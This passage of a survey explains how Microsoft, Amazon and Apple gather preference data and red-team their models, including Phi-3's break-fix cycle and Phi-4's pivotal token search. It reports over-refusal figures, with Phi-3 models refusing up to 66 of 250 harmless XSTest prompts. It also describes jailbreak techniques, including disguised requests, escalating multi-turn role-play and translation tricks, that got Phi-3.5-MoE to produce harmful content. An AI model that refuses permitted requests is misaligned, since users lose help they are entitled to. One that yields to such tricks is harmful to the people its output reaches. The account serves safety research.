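| Training on preferences | DPO and PPO, without settings | GRPO, with a penalty for length |
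| Measured effect of that stage | none published | gains of 5.99 and 14.41 points on Arena-Hard |

The comparison is a little unfair to Nova's developers. Chang and colleagues used public data, so they had no annotators, vendor contracts or internal guidelines to keep confidential. If Amazon published the size of its private dataset, rivals could estimate how much it spends on labels. Commercial caution is a weaker reason to withhold other details, such as how often Nova's annotators disagreed or how much the safety reward model reduced harmful answers.

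## Safety preferences and repeated red teaming: Phi-3's break-fix cycle

Amazon covers its use of red-team findings in a few sentences, while Microsoft wrote a separate paper about the process for Phi-3, a series of small models it released in 2024 for anyone to download. People can run a downloaded model without the filters a company might add to an online service, so safety depends more on the model's training. Microsoft calls its method a break-fix cycle, in which one team tries to make the model produce harmful answers, another trains it to stop, and the first team tries again.

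### The five steps and who does them

Microsoft divides the cycle into five steps:

1. The model team prepares safety data. It starts with public datasets, which it modifies, and adds new data in response to the red team's findings.
2. The model team mixes this with general preference data and trains the model, first with SFT and then with DPO.
3. The model team tests each version for safety and general quality, and shortlists release candidates.
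4. The AI Red Team tries to make the candidates produce harmful content.
5. Microsoft uses the benchmark results and the red team's findings to identify weaknesses, which determine the data for the next round.

The second and third steps form a smaller loop. The model team trained versions on different selections of the data and compared them before passing any to the red team.

Microsoft lists 12 contributors from the model team, 17 from the AI Red Team and two from its Office of Responsible AI. It doesn't assign the Office to a step or say who identified the weaknesses in the fifth step. The red team worked independently of the people doing the safety training. It took its harm categories from the company's Responsible AI Standard, so these didn't necessarily match those in the preference data. That makes the test stronger, because the red team could look for harms the training data had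 never covered.

Each round also lets Microsoft add pairs about the current model's mistakes, which DPO on a fixed dataset would miss. Apple's model committee had a similar purpose, but Apple's graders compared new answers in each round, while Microsoft mentions no such comparisons.

### Two public datasets and their modifications

The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) cites two public preference datasets as sources for the safety training, one from Anthropic and the other, BeaverTails, from Peking University.

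*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to a model and choose between two possible answers at each step. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for assistance with ordinary tasks and picked the better answer, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. To train a model to be harmless, developers therefore have to treat the answer picked in the harmlessness task as the rejected one. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

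Bai and colleagues warn that the harmlessness conversations in this design get worse as they go on, which helps to explore bad behaviour but is "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". They also found that reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other, while training on a mixture of both worked. Microsoft also mixed its data, but doesn't give the proportions.

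Microsoft had GPT-4 regenerate some answers in the public data and also rewrote questions as instructions, using a method from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* took 2,000 random questions from Anthropic's red-team data and used GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to turn each one into an instruction and write a safe response, usually a refusal. For example, "How can I steal from a shop?" might become "Describe how to steal from a shop." The conversion probably helps because a model that has learned to refuse the question may still follow the instruction.

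Microsoft generated the rest of its safety data in-house. It used Phi-3's unwanted outputs as the rejected answers in DPO. This corrects Phi-3 more directly than using another model's mistakes, because lowering the probability of a sentence Phi-3 would never write changes little. Microsoft doesn't say how many pairs came from each source.

### The route of one pair

Microsoft hasn't published its modified data, so outsiders can't trace a particular record into Phi-3, but the published methods show the route a BeaverTails record would take. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests models with a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Suppose this question were also in the BeaverTails dataset.

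An Anthropic crowdworker would probably have written the question. According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the instructions were to "make the AI behave badly" in an open-ended conversation. Ji and colleagues took only the first question of each conversation and discarded Anthropic's answers and the workers' choices between them. They had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, write several new answers to each question at a high temperature so that they would vary. One might be a plan for the theft and another a refusal.

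More than 70 annotators then judged the answers in two stages. In the first, an annotator checked an answer against 14 kinds of harm, including theft, and marked it safe only if it raised none of them. In the second, annotators ranked the answers to a question once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. The instructions told them to ignore law and morality when ranking helpfulness, so a more practical plan for a crime counted as more helpful. The refusal would therefore rank above the theft plan for harmlessness but below it for helpfulness. Microsoft doesn't say which ranking it used. It presumably used harmlessness here, since the helpfulness ranking would have trained Phi-3 to assist with theft.

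| Part of the record | Source in BeaverTails | Possible change at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Anthropic crowdworker | rewritten as an instruction |
| Preferred answer (refusal) | Alpaca-7B | replaced by an answer from GPT-4 |
| Rejected answer (theft plan) | Alpaca-7B | replaced, or kept as it was |
| Choice between the answers | BeaverTails annotator | no longer describes the pair if either answer changed |

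If GPT-4 wrote a new refusal, nobody compared it with the theft plan. The label is still almost certainly right, because few people would call the plan safer. But the label then rests on an assumption about what people would choose, and people contributed only the question and perhaps the judgement that the plan is harmful.

Microsoft had a good reason to replace answers. When both answers in a pair are unsafe, the preferred one is only the less harmful of the two, and DPO would still push the model towards it. In the larger version of BeaverTails, about 55% of the labeled answers are unsafe. If the answers to a question were unsafe independently, both would be unsafe in about 31% of pairs. The real share is probably higher, because some questions lead to unsafe answers more often.

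BeaverTails annotators gave the same safe or unsafe label 81.68% of the time, but they agreed on only 60.91% of harmlessness rankings and 62.39% of helpfulness rankings. Corrected for chance, the kappa is about 0.63 for the safety label and, if the ranking figure refers to the order of two answers, about 0.22 for the harmlessness ranking. Apple's figures for its own graders correspond to a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6. The order of a BeaverTails pair is therefore fairly trustworthy when one answer is safe and the other unsafe, but the order of two refusals may be close to random.

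For the first two weeks, annotators did the whole task in one pass. Annotators and researchers disagreed so much about what was harmless that a large part of the rankings was unusable. The task was therefore split into two stages, which raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

Ji and colleagues also publish the kind of information about annotators that Amazon withheld from Stanford. The annotators worked full-time, eight hours a day, for an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, when the minimum wage in Beijing was $3.55. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, which could narrow the range of preferences in the data. This may have affected Phi-3, but Microsoft's modifications make it impossible to say how much.

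### What a red-team finding leaves open

A red-team finding shows where a model needs more data, but not which answer people would prefer instead. For the red-teamer whose family has always eaten rice left out overnight, the model team could replace the original answer with any of three safer ones: a flat refusal to discuss food safety, a correction that explains the toxin, or a correction that also describes the symptoms to watch for.

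The BeaverTails instructions accept a flat refusal as safe but rank an answer with advice, objective facts or a legal basis above it. Microsoft doesn't say what rule it followed for Phi-3, who wrote the preferred answers for the red team's prompts or whether anyone compared alternatives. Where GPT-4 wrote the replacement answers, Phi-3 learned GPT-4's way of declining.

In Anthropic's data, a worker who picked the more harmful of two answers identified a weakness and made a comparison with the same click, so the two are easy to confuse. The comparison shows only which answer was worse, and the other may have been almost as bad.

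Red-team findings also don't measure how often a model fails. Red-teamers search for failures, so a hundred successful attacks may reflect a weak model or a skilled attacker. One of the eight lessons in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's own red team, is that red teaming is not safety benchmarking.

### How the red team tested Phi-3

The red team imagined two kinds of user. A "low-skilled adversary" is a typical chatbot user who asks directly for harmful content. An "intermediate adversary" tries to get around the safety training, for example by disguising the request or using publicly known tricks. For both, the team used single prompts and conversations of five or eight turns. GPT-4 played the low-skilled user in the longer conversations. People led the intermediate user's conversations, often starting with harmless requests and escalating gradually.

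*PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024), a paper about the red team's software, reports that the team sent over a thousand prompts covering 15 harm categories. Software scored the answers, and according to Microsoft, the team checked the scores by hand and corrected them where necessary.

Neither paper gives the number of rounds. Microsoft writes only of "several". According to Lopez Munoz and colleagues, the red team spent six weeks preparing data and testing text and image models, which probably left time for only a handful of rounds. The papers differ on languages. Lopez Munoz and colleagues list translation into less common languages among the techniques, but Microsoft says it red teamed the original Phi-3 models in English.

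### Harmful answers before and after

After several rounds of the break-fix cycle, Phi-3 produced 75% less harmful content, on average, on a dataset of prompts that the red team had used. Microsoft warns that the percentages in its chart are inflated because the red team designed the prompts to elicit harm, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users would get a harmful answer.

It's not clear how Microsoft calculated the average. Suppose that the rate of harmful answers fell from 40% to 4% for violence and from 10% to 4% for hate speech. The average of the two reductions, 90% and 60%, is 75%, but the average rate across both categories fell from 25% to 4%, a reduction of 84%. The reduction also varied by category. Lopez Munoz and colleagues say that harmful content from Phi-3-mini, the smallest model, fell significantly in every category, although their chart includes only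 seven of the 15.

Microsoft also claims that a single round of fine-tuning would have achieved less than several rounds. The 75% figure doesn't test this, because it compares the finished models with models that had no safety training at all. Part of the gain could have come from the first round, when the model team trained on the public datasets. Microsoft could test the claim by reporting harmful answers on a fixed set of prompts after each round. A better test would be to train another model once on all the data from the cycle. If that model did as well, the benefit would come from the red team's findings, and retraining after each batch would add nothing.

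### Benchmarks and refusals of harmless requests

Microsoft also compared the finished models with models from other developers. In its internal benchmark, GPT-4 played a user with bad intentions and then scored the model's answers. XSTest, a public benchmark, contains 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that only look dangerous, such as questions about violent historical events. The first two columns of the table give the share of answers that GPT-4 scored as harmful.

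| Model | Harmful answers when pressed to break its rules | Harmful summaries | Harmful XSTest prompts refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 12.3% | 10.0% | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 10.7% | 11.0% | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 11.1% | 11.2% | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B (Google) | 11.4% | 10.3% | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 13.0% | 8.2% | 81.5% | 2.4% |
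| Mistral 7B | 15.6% | 22.3% | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Microsoft describes the Phi-3 models as better than or comparable to the others in all five scenarios of its internal benchmark, which is fair for most of them. For example, when GPT-4 prompted the models for third parties' protected text, about 25% of Phi-3's answers were defective, compared with 37% for Llama 3 and 56% for Mistral. But Llama 3 produced fewer harmful summaries than any Phi-3 model. It also kept closer to the information in the prompt than Phi-3-mini, with an error score of 0.328 against 0.603 on a scale from 0 to 4. Microsoft doesn't report how many conversations it simulated, so small differences may be due to chance.

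The clearest drawback is that the Phi-3 models refuse harmless requests. Of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, Phi-3-small refused 66, Phi-3-mini 58 and Phi-3-medium 31. Llama 3 refused six, and also refused more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium. Microsoft says that Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium, which understates a fivefold difference in needless refusals. Microsoft reports no XSTest scores from before the safety training, so it is unclear how much of the excess caution came from the cycle.

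The *Phi-3 Technical Report* says that Microsoft used the same safety datasets for the larger models as for Phi-3-mini, with slightly more examples. Phi-3-small nevertheless refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as Phi-3-medium. The models differ in size and design, and Microsoft doesn't explain the gap, but it shows that a mix of refusals and ordinary answers that suits one model can make another too cautious.

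Results on other public tests were mixed. The Phi-3 models were better than Mistral and Gemma at recognising hate speech. On a fairness test, which checks whether answers stay the same when only an attribute such as gender changes, Phi-3-small scored 0.589 and Gemma 0.950. Microsoft notes that these tests mostly measure how well a model understands risks, so a good score doesn't mean that the model writes harmless text.

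### Would the repairs hold on new prompts?

The AI Red Team found the faults, the model team repaired them, and the red team measured harmful answers from Phi-3-mini before and after the repairs. This separation matters because people who test their own repairs may, even unintentionally, avoid the cases they suspect will fail. However, both teams belong to Microsoft, and no outside body repeated the test.

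A bigger problem is that Microsoft doesn't say whether the prompts behind the 75% figure were held out from the training data or include the ones that exposed the faults. If the model team built training data around a food safety attack and the red team then repeated that attack, a safe response would show that the model had learned that case, but it might still fail on a new attack about cooked chicken.

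For example, suppose the model fails on 40 of 100 old prompts before the repair and 10 after it. On 100 new prompts of similar difficulty, it might fail on 40 before and 25 after. The reduction would be 75% on the old prompts but only 38% on the new ones. Microsoft's result is compatible with a gap like this or with no gap.

Microsoft used the benchmarks throughout the process to compare versions and choose release candidates, so they don't fill this gap. Picking the best of many versions by a score tends to make the chosen version look a little better than it is. GPT-4 also rewrote training answers, played a user for the red team, and both questioned and scored the models in the internal benchmark. A harm that GPT-4 doesn't recognise could therefore get through several stages. The red team's manual checks reduce this risk for its own results, but Microsoft mentions no similar check for the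 benchmark.

Better evidence comes from Phi-3.5-Vision, which also takes images. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* compares versions with and without safety training on three benchmarks, where 10 is the best score. Safety training raised the scores from 7.06 to 8.16 on Microsoft's internal benchmark and from 3.56 to 5.44 and 4.66 to 9.10 on two public ones. The benchmark prompts didn't come from the red team's attacks on the model. But Microsoft had built some of the training data to cover harm categories from internal and public benchmarks, so the model had trained on the categories, even if not on the prompts themselves.

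A later test of Phi-3.5-MoE was less encouraging. This larger multilingual model had gone through the same process as Phi-3, and fluent speakers then tested it by hand in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. In all four languages, it usually refused direct requests for harmful content and resisted common tricks. But when testers used role-play over several turns, it produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech, including in English. Microsoft doesn't report fixing this. The model also often refused in English when the request was in another language, which suggests it had learned to refuse mainly from English examples.

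Microsoft says it did not extensively test less widely used languages, and that safety training in English may not transfer to them. It also says that no single set of metrics can capture all of a model's risks, and that the Phi-3 models have the same fundamental limitations as any modern language model. It tells developers to add their own safeguards before using the models for legal or health advice.

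Microsoft continued the cycle with later models. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the red team spent two weeks testing Phi-4, released in December 2024, and found that it behaved much like the Phi-3 family. The team still found several risky behaviours, which Microsoft addressed with further rounds of safety training. Phi-4 resisted a wide range of attacks, including some that the team had generated automatically against Phi-3-medium. The report gives no rates of harmful answers and calls for more red teaming across other scenarios and kinds of harm.

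Microsoft kept using public preference data, although it also trained Phi-4 on machine-labeled pairs. The model card for Phi-4-mini, in a copy on NVIDIA's *microsoft phi 4 mini instruct* page, describes safety training with SFT, DPO and RLHF on "human-labeled and synthetic" English data. The data included public datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, which the card doesn't name.

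## Training signals that do not come from people: Phi-4 and Apple in 2026

Microsoft trained Phi-4 with two rounds of DPO on about 1.09 million pairs. Based on the counts in the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, people picked the better output in at most about 4% of them. For the rest, Microsoft used a known answer, a software test or OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose. These pairs have the same format as human preference data, and DPO handles them in the same way. Microsoft says it uses DPO "to align the model with human preferences".

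| Round | Kind of pair | Number | What decided which output was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiple-choice questions | 132,859 | known answers |
| 1 | Mathematics | 76,552 | known answers |
| 1 | Code in six languages | 37,886 | tests |
| 2 | Answers compared on accuracy | 532,000 | one score from GPT-4o |
| 2 | Answers compared overall | 266,000 | the average of three scores from GPT-4o |
| Both | Admitting ignorance, and safety | 46,842 | known answers for the first, partly human labels for the second |

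Only the last row could contain human choices, because Microsoft again used Anthropic's data and BeaverTails for safety training. Microsoft doesn't say how many of these pairs concern safety or how many kept a human label.

### Finding the token that decides an answer

For the first round, Microsoft developed pivotal token search, which is based on the observation that a few tokens often decide whether an answer is correct. In Microsoft's example, GPT-4o solves a competition problem 31% of the time. In one correct answer, the word "negative" makes success much more likely, and a later "(a" lowers the chance of success again. If that whole answer became the preferred half of a DPO pair, training would also make "(a" more likely. The effect would be strong because GPT-4o had given "(a" a probability of only 0.12.

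Suppose the search starts from an easier, made-up question. A jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount, and the model has to give the original price, which is $100.

1. The model writes an answer, which begins "To find it, divide 80 by 0.8".
2. To estimate the chance of success at some point, a program cuts the answer off there, has the model finish it many times, and counts how many versions reach $100.
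3. The program compares the chances at the start and end of a stretch of text. If they differ by less than a set threshold, it drops the stretch. Otherwise it splits the stretch in half and checks each half, down to single tokens.
4. A single token that changes the chance by at least the threshold is pivotal, and the program builds a DPO pair around it.

| Last token so far | Chance of a correct final answer |
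|---|---|
| (question only) | 0.45 |
| To | 0.45 |
| find | 0.44 |
| it | 0.42 |
| , | 0.40 |
| divide | 0.90 |
| 80 | 0.91 |
| by | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the program splits the whole stretch because the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.45 to 0.97. The first four tokens change the chance by only 0.05, so the program drops them. It also drops "by 0.8", which adds 0.06. Splitting "divide 80" then isolates "divide", which raises the chance from 0.40 to 0.90. The program needed estimates at five points instead of all nine. For a 500-token answer with one pivotal token, it would need about 11 instead of 501.

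The prompt of the new pair is the question followed by "To find it,". The preferred output is the single token "divide". The program picks the rejected token from the versions it has already sampled from this point. Suppose 59% of them continue with "add", meaning to add 20% of 80, and only 5% of those reach $100, so "add" is rejected. DPO then makes "divide" more likely and "add" less likely after these words. No other token in the answer enters the loss.

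The search can miss pivotal tokens whose effects cancel out. If one token raised the chance of a correct answer from 0.4 to 0.9 and another in the same stretch brought it back to 0.45, the program would measure a change of 0.05 and drop both. It can also find false pivotal tokens if it samples too few completions. Microsoft used 529 per token in its illustration but doesn't give the number for the training data. With 20 per point, two estimates of an unchanged chance of 0.5 would differ by 0.2 or more about a quarter of the time. Microsoft kept only questions that the model gets right between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy and very hard ones.

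A pivotal token may look no better to a person than the alternative. In one of Microsoft's pairs, the two tokens lead to equally valid ways of solving an equation, but the model makes fewer mistakes when it cross-multiplies. Human graders couldn't have supplied this label because they can't see how often the model would go wrong from a given point.

### Pairs that GPT-4o labeled

Microsoft calls the second round judge-guided DPO. The company took prompts from public instruction datasets, added some about safety, and collected answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 itself. It used GPT-4o as the judge, with instructions to list the faults in each answer, classify them as problems of comprehension, logic, fact or style, and discuss the main differences between the answers before scoring accuracy, style and detail from 1 to 5. These scores determined the preferred answer in 798,000 of the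 round's roughly 850,000 pairs.

The two ways of using the scores can give opposite labels. Suppose GPT-4o gives "throw the rice away" 5 for accuracy, 3 for style and 3 for detail, and gives a friendly, thorough answer that recommends eating the rice steaming hot 2, 5 and 5. The first answer is preferred on accuracy, but the second, dangerous answer is preferred on the average, by 4.0 to 3.67. Microsoft used accuracy alone for twice as many pairs as the average, which limits the effect of such errors.

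GPT-4o also judged its own answers. If it favoured its own style, DPO would have moved Phi-4 towards that style. In its discussion of benchmarks, Microsoft warns that language model judges may put style and fluency ahead of sound reasoning, but it reports no check of GPT-4o's labels against human choices. A language model had also selected the SFT examples, choosing the best of several generated answers to each prompt.

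### What each round changed

Microsoft tested the model after SFT, after each round alone and after both rounds.

| Test | SFT only | Pivotal tokens only | GPT-4o's labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 77.9 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests, scored by a judge model) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
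| DROP (questions about a passage) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Pivotal tokens account for the whole gain in mathematics, while GPT-4o's labels raised the Arena-Hard score more. A GPT-4 model also scores Arena-Hard, so part of the gain from those labels may come from learning to write answers that such a judge rates highly. But pivotal tokens alone raised the score by 9.8 points, and most of their data included no judge's ratings, so this effect can't explain all of the improvement on Arena-Hard.

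GPT-4o's labels seem to have lowered Phi-4's score on DROP, which fell from 86.1 to 75.5 when Microsoft added the second round. Microsoft thinks the DROP score doesn't accurately reflect Phi-4's ability. That may be true of the score's level, but the scoring method was the same before and after the second round. The score may have fallen because a judge that rewards detail encourages longer answers, which are harder to match automatically with the expected answer.

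Both rounds also included pairs meant to reduce hallucination, where a model invents facts. Before this training, Phi-4 almost never admitted it didn't know something. For each of many trivia questions, Microsoft ran the model several times to estimate how often it was right. GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, a refusal, an unanswerable version of the question and a refusal to answer that version. Microsoft then used SFT to train Phi-4 to answer questions it usually got right and decline the rest. For DPO, Microsoft preferred a correct answer to a refusal if the model was sometimes right, and a refusal to a wrong answer if it was sometimes wrong. These pairs used only the first five tokens of each response.

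Microsoft's researchers ranked a correct answer above a refusal, and a refusal above a wrong answer, based on their own judgement of what users want. People might reasonably disagree with this order. Someone trying to remember an actor's name may prefer a guess to a refusal, while someone asking about a drug dose almost certainly wouldn't.

Phi-4 declined to answer more questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, as post-training went on. Its score still fell from 3.7 to 3.0, because avoiding mistakes raises it only a little. Microsoft gives the example of a model that gets 6% of answers right and 94% wrong, then learns to get 3% right, get 3% wrong and decline the rest. Its score would drop slightly, although it would make 3 mistakes per 100 questions instead of 94. Phi-4 still sometimes invents a biography when the prompt contains a plausible name.

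### The human judgement left in Phi-4

Human input remains at other stages. Microsoft collected tens of millions of problems and solutions from websites and other datasets, and found these questions substantially more effective than synthetic ones. Many of the questions lacked accurate solutions, so Microsoft had a model attempt them repeatedly and replaced the solutions with the majority answer. A "known answer" in Phi-4's data can therefore come from a model.

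The researchers also wrote every question in their own test, PhiBench, and gave the judge model detailed scoring notes, which made its scores more consistent. They used PhiBench to choose data mixtures and training settings and to find weaknesses that new data should address. A few people's idea of a good answer could therefore influence the whole model through PhiBench and the three criteria in GPT-4o's instructions, even though those people labeled none of the training pairs.

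### Later Phi models

In March 2025, Microsoft still listed human-labeled data for Phi-4-mini's safety training. The reasoning models that followed in April relied on other signals. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT on more than 1.4 million prompts, with answers from OpenAI's o3-mini. For safety prompts, Microsoft set its standards by giving o3-mini detailed written guidelines instead of having people choose between answers. It then removed the guidelines from the training examples so that Phi-4-reasoning would learn the behaviour without being told the rules.

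A second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, went through 90 steps of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems. Abdin and colleagues used rules to calculate the reward, to avoid the complexity of a learned reward model and the risk that Phi-4-reasoning-plus would exploit it. A correct answer earned between 0.5 and 1, losing points only if it was extremely long. A wrong answer earned between −1 and −0.5, and very short ones scored worst, to encourage the model to think for longer. If the scoring program couldn't find a final answer in the expected format, another language model checked the result. The model's score on the AIME competition rose by more than 10%.

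Abdin and colleagues rewrote some problems to make the answers easy to check. One original problem asks for a proof that triangle ABC has two equal sides, given that certain smaller triangles inside it have equal perimeters. The new version sets AB to 13 and BC to 10 and asks for the length of AC. But the perimeter conditions require AB and BC to be equal, so no such triangle exists. A rule-based reward would still mark answers right or wrong against the stored number, even though that number is wrong. This one example doesn't show that the other rewritten problems are faulty.

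The reasoning models also inherited Phi-4's preference training. Abdin and colleagues could have started from a version of Phi-4 without it, and both versions reasoned about equally well, but they chose the finished Phi-4 because it did slightly better on safety. They attribute this difference to its extra safety training.

*Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) describes a smaller model that was also trained on another model's answers and then with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning raised the share of problems the model could solve within a set number of attempts by about 7 percentage points on average.

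*Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, March 2026) describes a model built on Phi-4-reasoning that also takes images. Its three training stages include extra safety data but no preference training. GPT-4o and o4-mini rewrote wrong answers in public datasets, and in some cases checked answers or voted on them. People spent five to ten minutes looking through samples of each dataset and sorted them into categories such as "good questions with wrong answers". Asking models to write better questions mostly failed, which fits the results with synthetic questions for Phi-4.

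Microsoft hasn't given up human preference data altogether. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, about a model outside the Phi series, calls it "a direct signal" of whether higher benchmark scores mean a better experience for users. That suggests Microsoft uses it in testing. For training, Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1* page lists SFT on model-written answers and reinforcement learning in areas that include verifiable reasoning and software engineering.

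### Apple's 2026 account and the outputs of Gemini

Apple's June 2026 post is too short to show whether Apple made a similar change. Apple names SFT and "multi-stage reinforcement learning" as training methods. Its listed data sources are public, licensed, purchased, open-source and synthetic data, plus data from "dedicated studies". The post doesn't mention collecting preference data. It mentions human graders only in tests of finished models, and native speakers helped refine Apple's red teaming.

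The omission is weak evidence. The "dedicated studies" could include sessions where people compare answers, or they could just as easily be recordings of speech for the new voices and dictation. Purchased or open-source data could also contain human preferences. Apple's 2025 recipe combined a reward model with rules, and the several stages of reinforcement learning could do the same.

According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, Apple's vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, said that Apple had trained four of the five new models on proprietary data with reinforcement learning and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* attributes the description "distillation-based" to him, but in the MacRumors article that wording is MacRumors' own. Subramanya compared the quality of the fifth model, AFM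 3 Cloud Pro, to Gemini's, but MacRumors doesn't report how Apple trained it.

"Outputs" could mean at least three things. Gemini could write the answer about the rice, which Apple's model would then learn to imitate. It could compare two answers by Apple's model and pick the better one, as GPT-4o did for Phi-4. Or its answer could be the preferred half of a DPO pair, with an answer from Apple's model as the rejected half. Only the second use would directly replace a human grader. MacRumors interpreted the arrangement as distillation, which fits the first use best.

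Outsiders can't settle this by examining the models. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) studied the larger of Apple's two on-device models without opening its files. The only part of Google's work he could measure was the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and has the same vocabulary as Google's open Gemma 3 model. He also found that Apple had published no model card for the model he studied.

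Apple may soon collect another kind of human data. It has so far ruled out training on users' interactions, but on 5 October 2026, MacRumors reported that code in a test version of Apple's TV software contained a setting to "help improve foundation models and Siri". The setting lets Apple collect users' text and audio interactions with Siri, Dictation and Translate if they allow it. These records would show what people ask for, but not which of two answers they prefer.

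### Do companies still need human labels?

Phi-4 is good evidence that a model can improve a great deal with few human labels. GPT-4o helped write and judge Phi-4's training data, but Phi-4 scored higher on GPQA (56.1 against 50.6) and MATH (80.4 against 74.6). Those are the only two of the 13 tests in Microsoft's main comparison on which Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, and both have answers that can be checked objectively. On Arena-Hard, which a judge model scores, Phi-4 got 75.4 and GPT-4o got 75.6.

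Pivotal token search needs a way to check whether an answer is correct. It works for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code, but not for a retirement toast, which has no correct answer from which to calculate a chance of success. Microsoft could have had GPT-4o score the toasts, but then the search would only find words that raise GPT-4o's scores. Some skills need their own training data even when a program can check the answers. A program can check whether an answer has exactly three bullet points, yet Phi-4 scored 63.0 on IFEval, which tests instructions of this kind, against GPT-4o's 84.8. Microsoft says it hadn't emphasised such instructions in its synthetic data.

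For everything else, human preferences enter indirectly, through a judge model. OpenAI has said that it fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF. It has published little about how it trained GPT-4o, but human comparisons very probably shaped that model too. When GPT-4o rates one response above another, it is applying what it learned from other people's choices, made under guidelines that Microsoft didn't write and may never have seen. Amazon's Rufus-Air team similarly relied on an open reward model.

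Second-hand preferences also carry a different kind of error. When 100 graders each independently misjudge a pair 20% of the time, the majority will almost always be right. But if GPT-4o slightly overrates a confident tone, it does so across all 798,000 pairs, and adding more pairs won't cancel the error. Still, Apple's graders disagreed on 20 to 30% of samples, and a good judge model could well be more consistent than one hurried person. The better source probably depends on the task.

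Microsoft could test the effect of replacing GPT-4o with human judges by having people label the same pairs, training one model on each set of labels, and having a separate group of people compare the results. Its published tests show the effect of leaving out a round of DPO, but not of changing the judge.

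## Human judgements that measure a model and human judgements that train it

When a grader prefers "throw the rice away" to "steaming hot", that choice can be used to train a model or to evaluate one. In training, it goes into a reward model or DPO and changes the assistant. In evaluation, the grader compares an already trained assistant's answer with another model's, and the choice counts as a win for the preferred model.

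Graders' random mistakes mostly cancel out when their choices are added up, so a few hundred to a few thousand choices can show which of two models people prefer. Training usually takes far more choices, because the reward model has to use individual ones to learn what makes an answer good.

Companies have good reasons to describe the human judgements that measure their models and say little about those that train them. A high win rate helps promote a model, while details of the training data could help a rival. Amazon's first Nova report describes both kinds, but in very different levels of detail. The table compares its human tests of Nova Reel, the video model, with the preference data for its text models.

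| | Evaluation of Nova Reel | Preference data for Nova's text models |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | about 700 prompts | not given |
| Judges | an outside vendor's annotators | not given in the report |
| Judgements per comparison | three | not given |
| Conflicting judgements | majority vote | not given |
| Quality control | experts checked 5 to 10% of each batch | not given |

Human evaluations can influence a model even if its reward model never trains on them. Apple used GPT-4o as a judge to improve its 2025 models in many languages, and tuned prompts until the automatic results agreed well with human evaluations. This let Apple try out changes faster. Graders' choices could therefore affect which versions of the assistant Apple kept.

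### Apple's results in 2025 and 2026

In its July 2025 report, Apple wrote that RLHF led to a "16:9 win/loss rate" over SFT in human evaluations. The RLHF model therefore won 64% of the comparisons in which graders preferred one answer. The figure appears in the report's discussion of languages, and Apple (2025) also links it to multilingual data in its announcement. It may therefore not describe English alone, or the phone and server models separately.

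Apple doesn't say how many comparisons it made. With 50 decided comparisons, the 95% confidence interval around 64% would run from about 51% to 77%, and with 1,000, from about 61% to 67%. The ratio also doesn't show how much better the answers were. RLHF could have improved nearly every answer a little, or it could have clearly improved the answers to 28% of the decided prompts and made no difference on the rest, where graders would split evenly.

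Apple also compared its 2025 models with rivals. Graders preferred the phone model to Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen-2.5-3B and the server model to Meta's Llama 4 Scout, but they preferred OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much larger Qwen-3-235B to the server model.

In its June 2026 post, Apple published more human results but no comparisons with rivals. In-house graders compared Apple's models with their predecessors on instruction following, truthfulness and presentation. AFM 3 Core is the new 3-billion-parameter phone model, and AFM 3 Cloud is the main server model. The dictation test compared a third model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, with Apple's previous dictation system. The first two columns are Apple's figures, and the others are calculated from them, assuming graders had no preference on the remaining prompts.

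| Test | New preferred | Old preferred | No preference | New model's share of decided comparisons | New model's score with ties as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% | 66% | 61% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% | 88% | 78% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, questions about images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% | 80% | 64% |
| Dictation, overall quality | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% | 72% | 64% |

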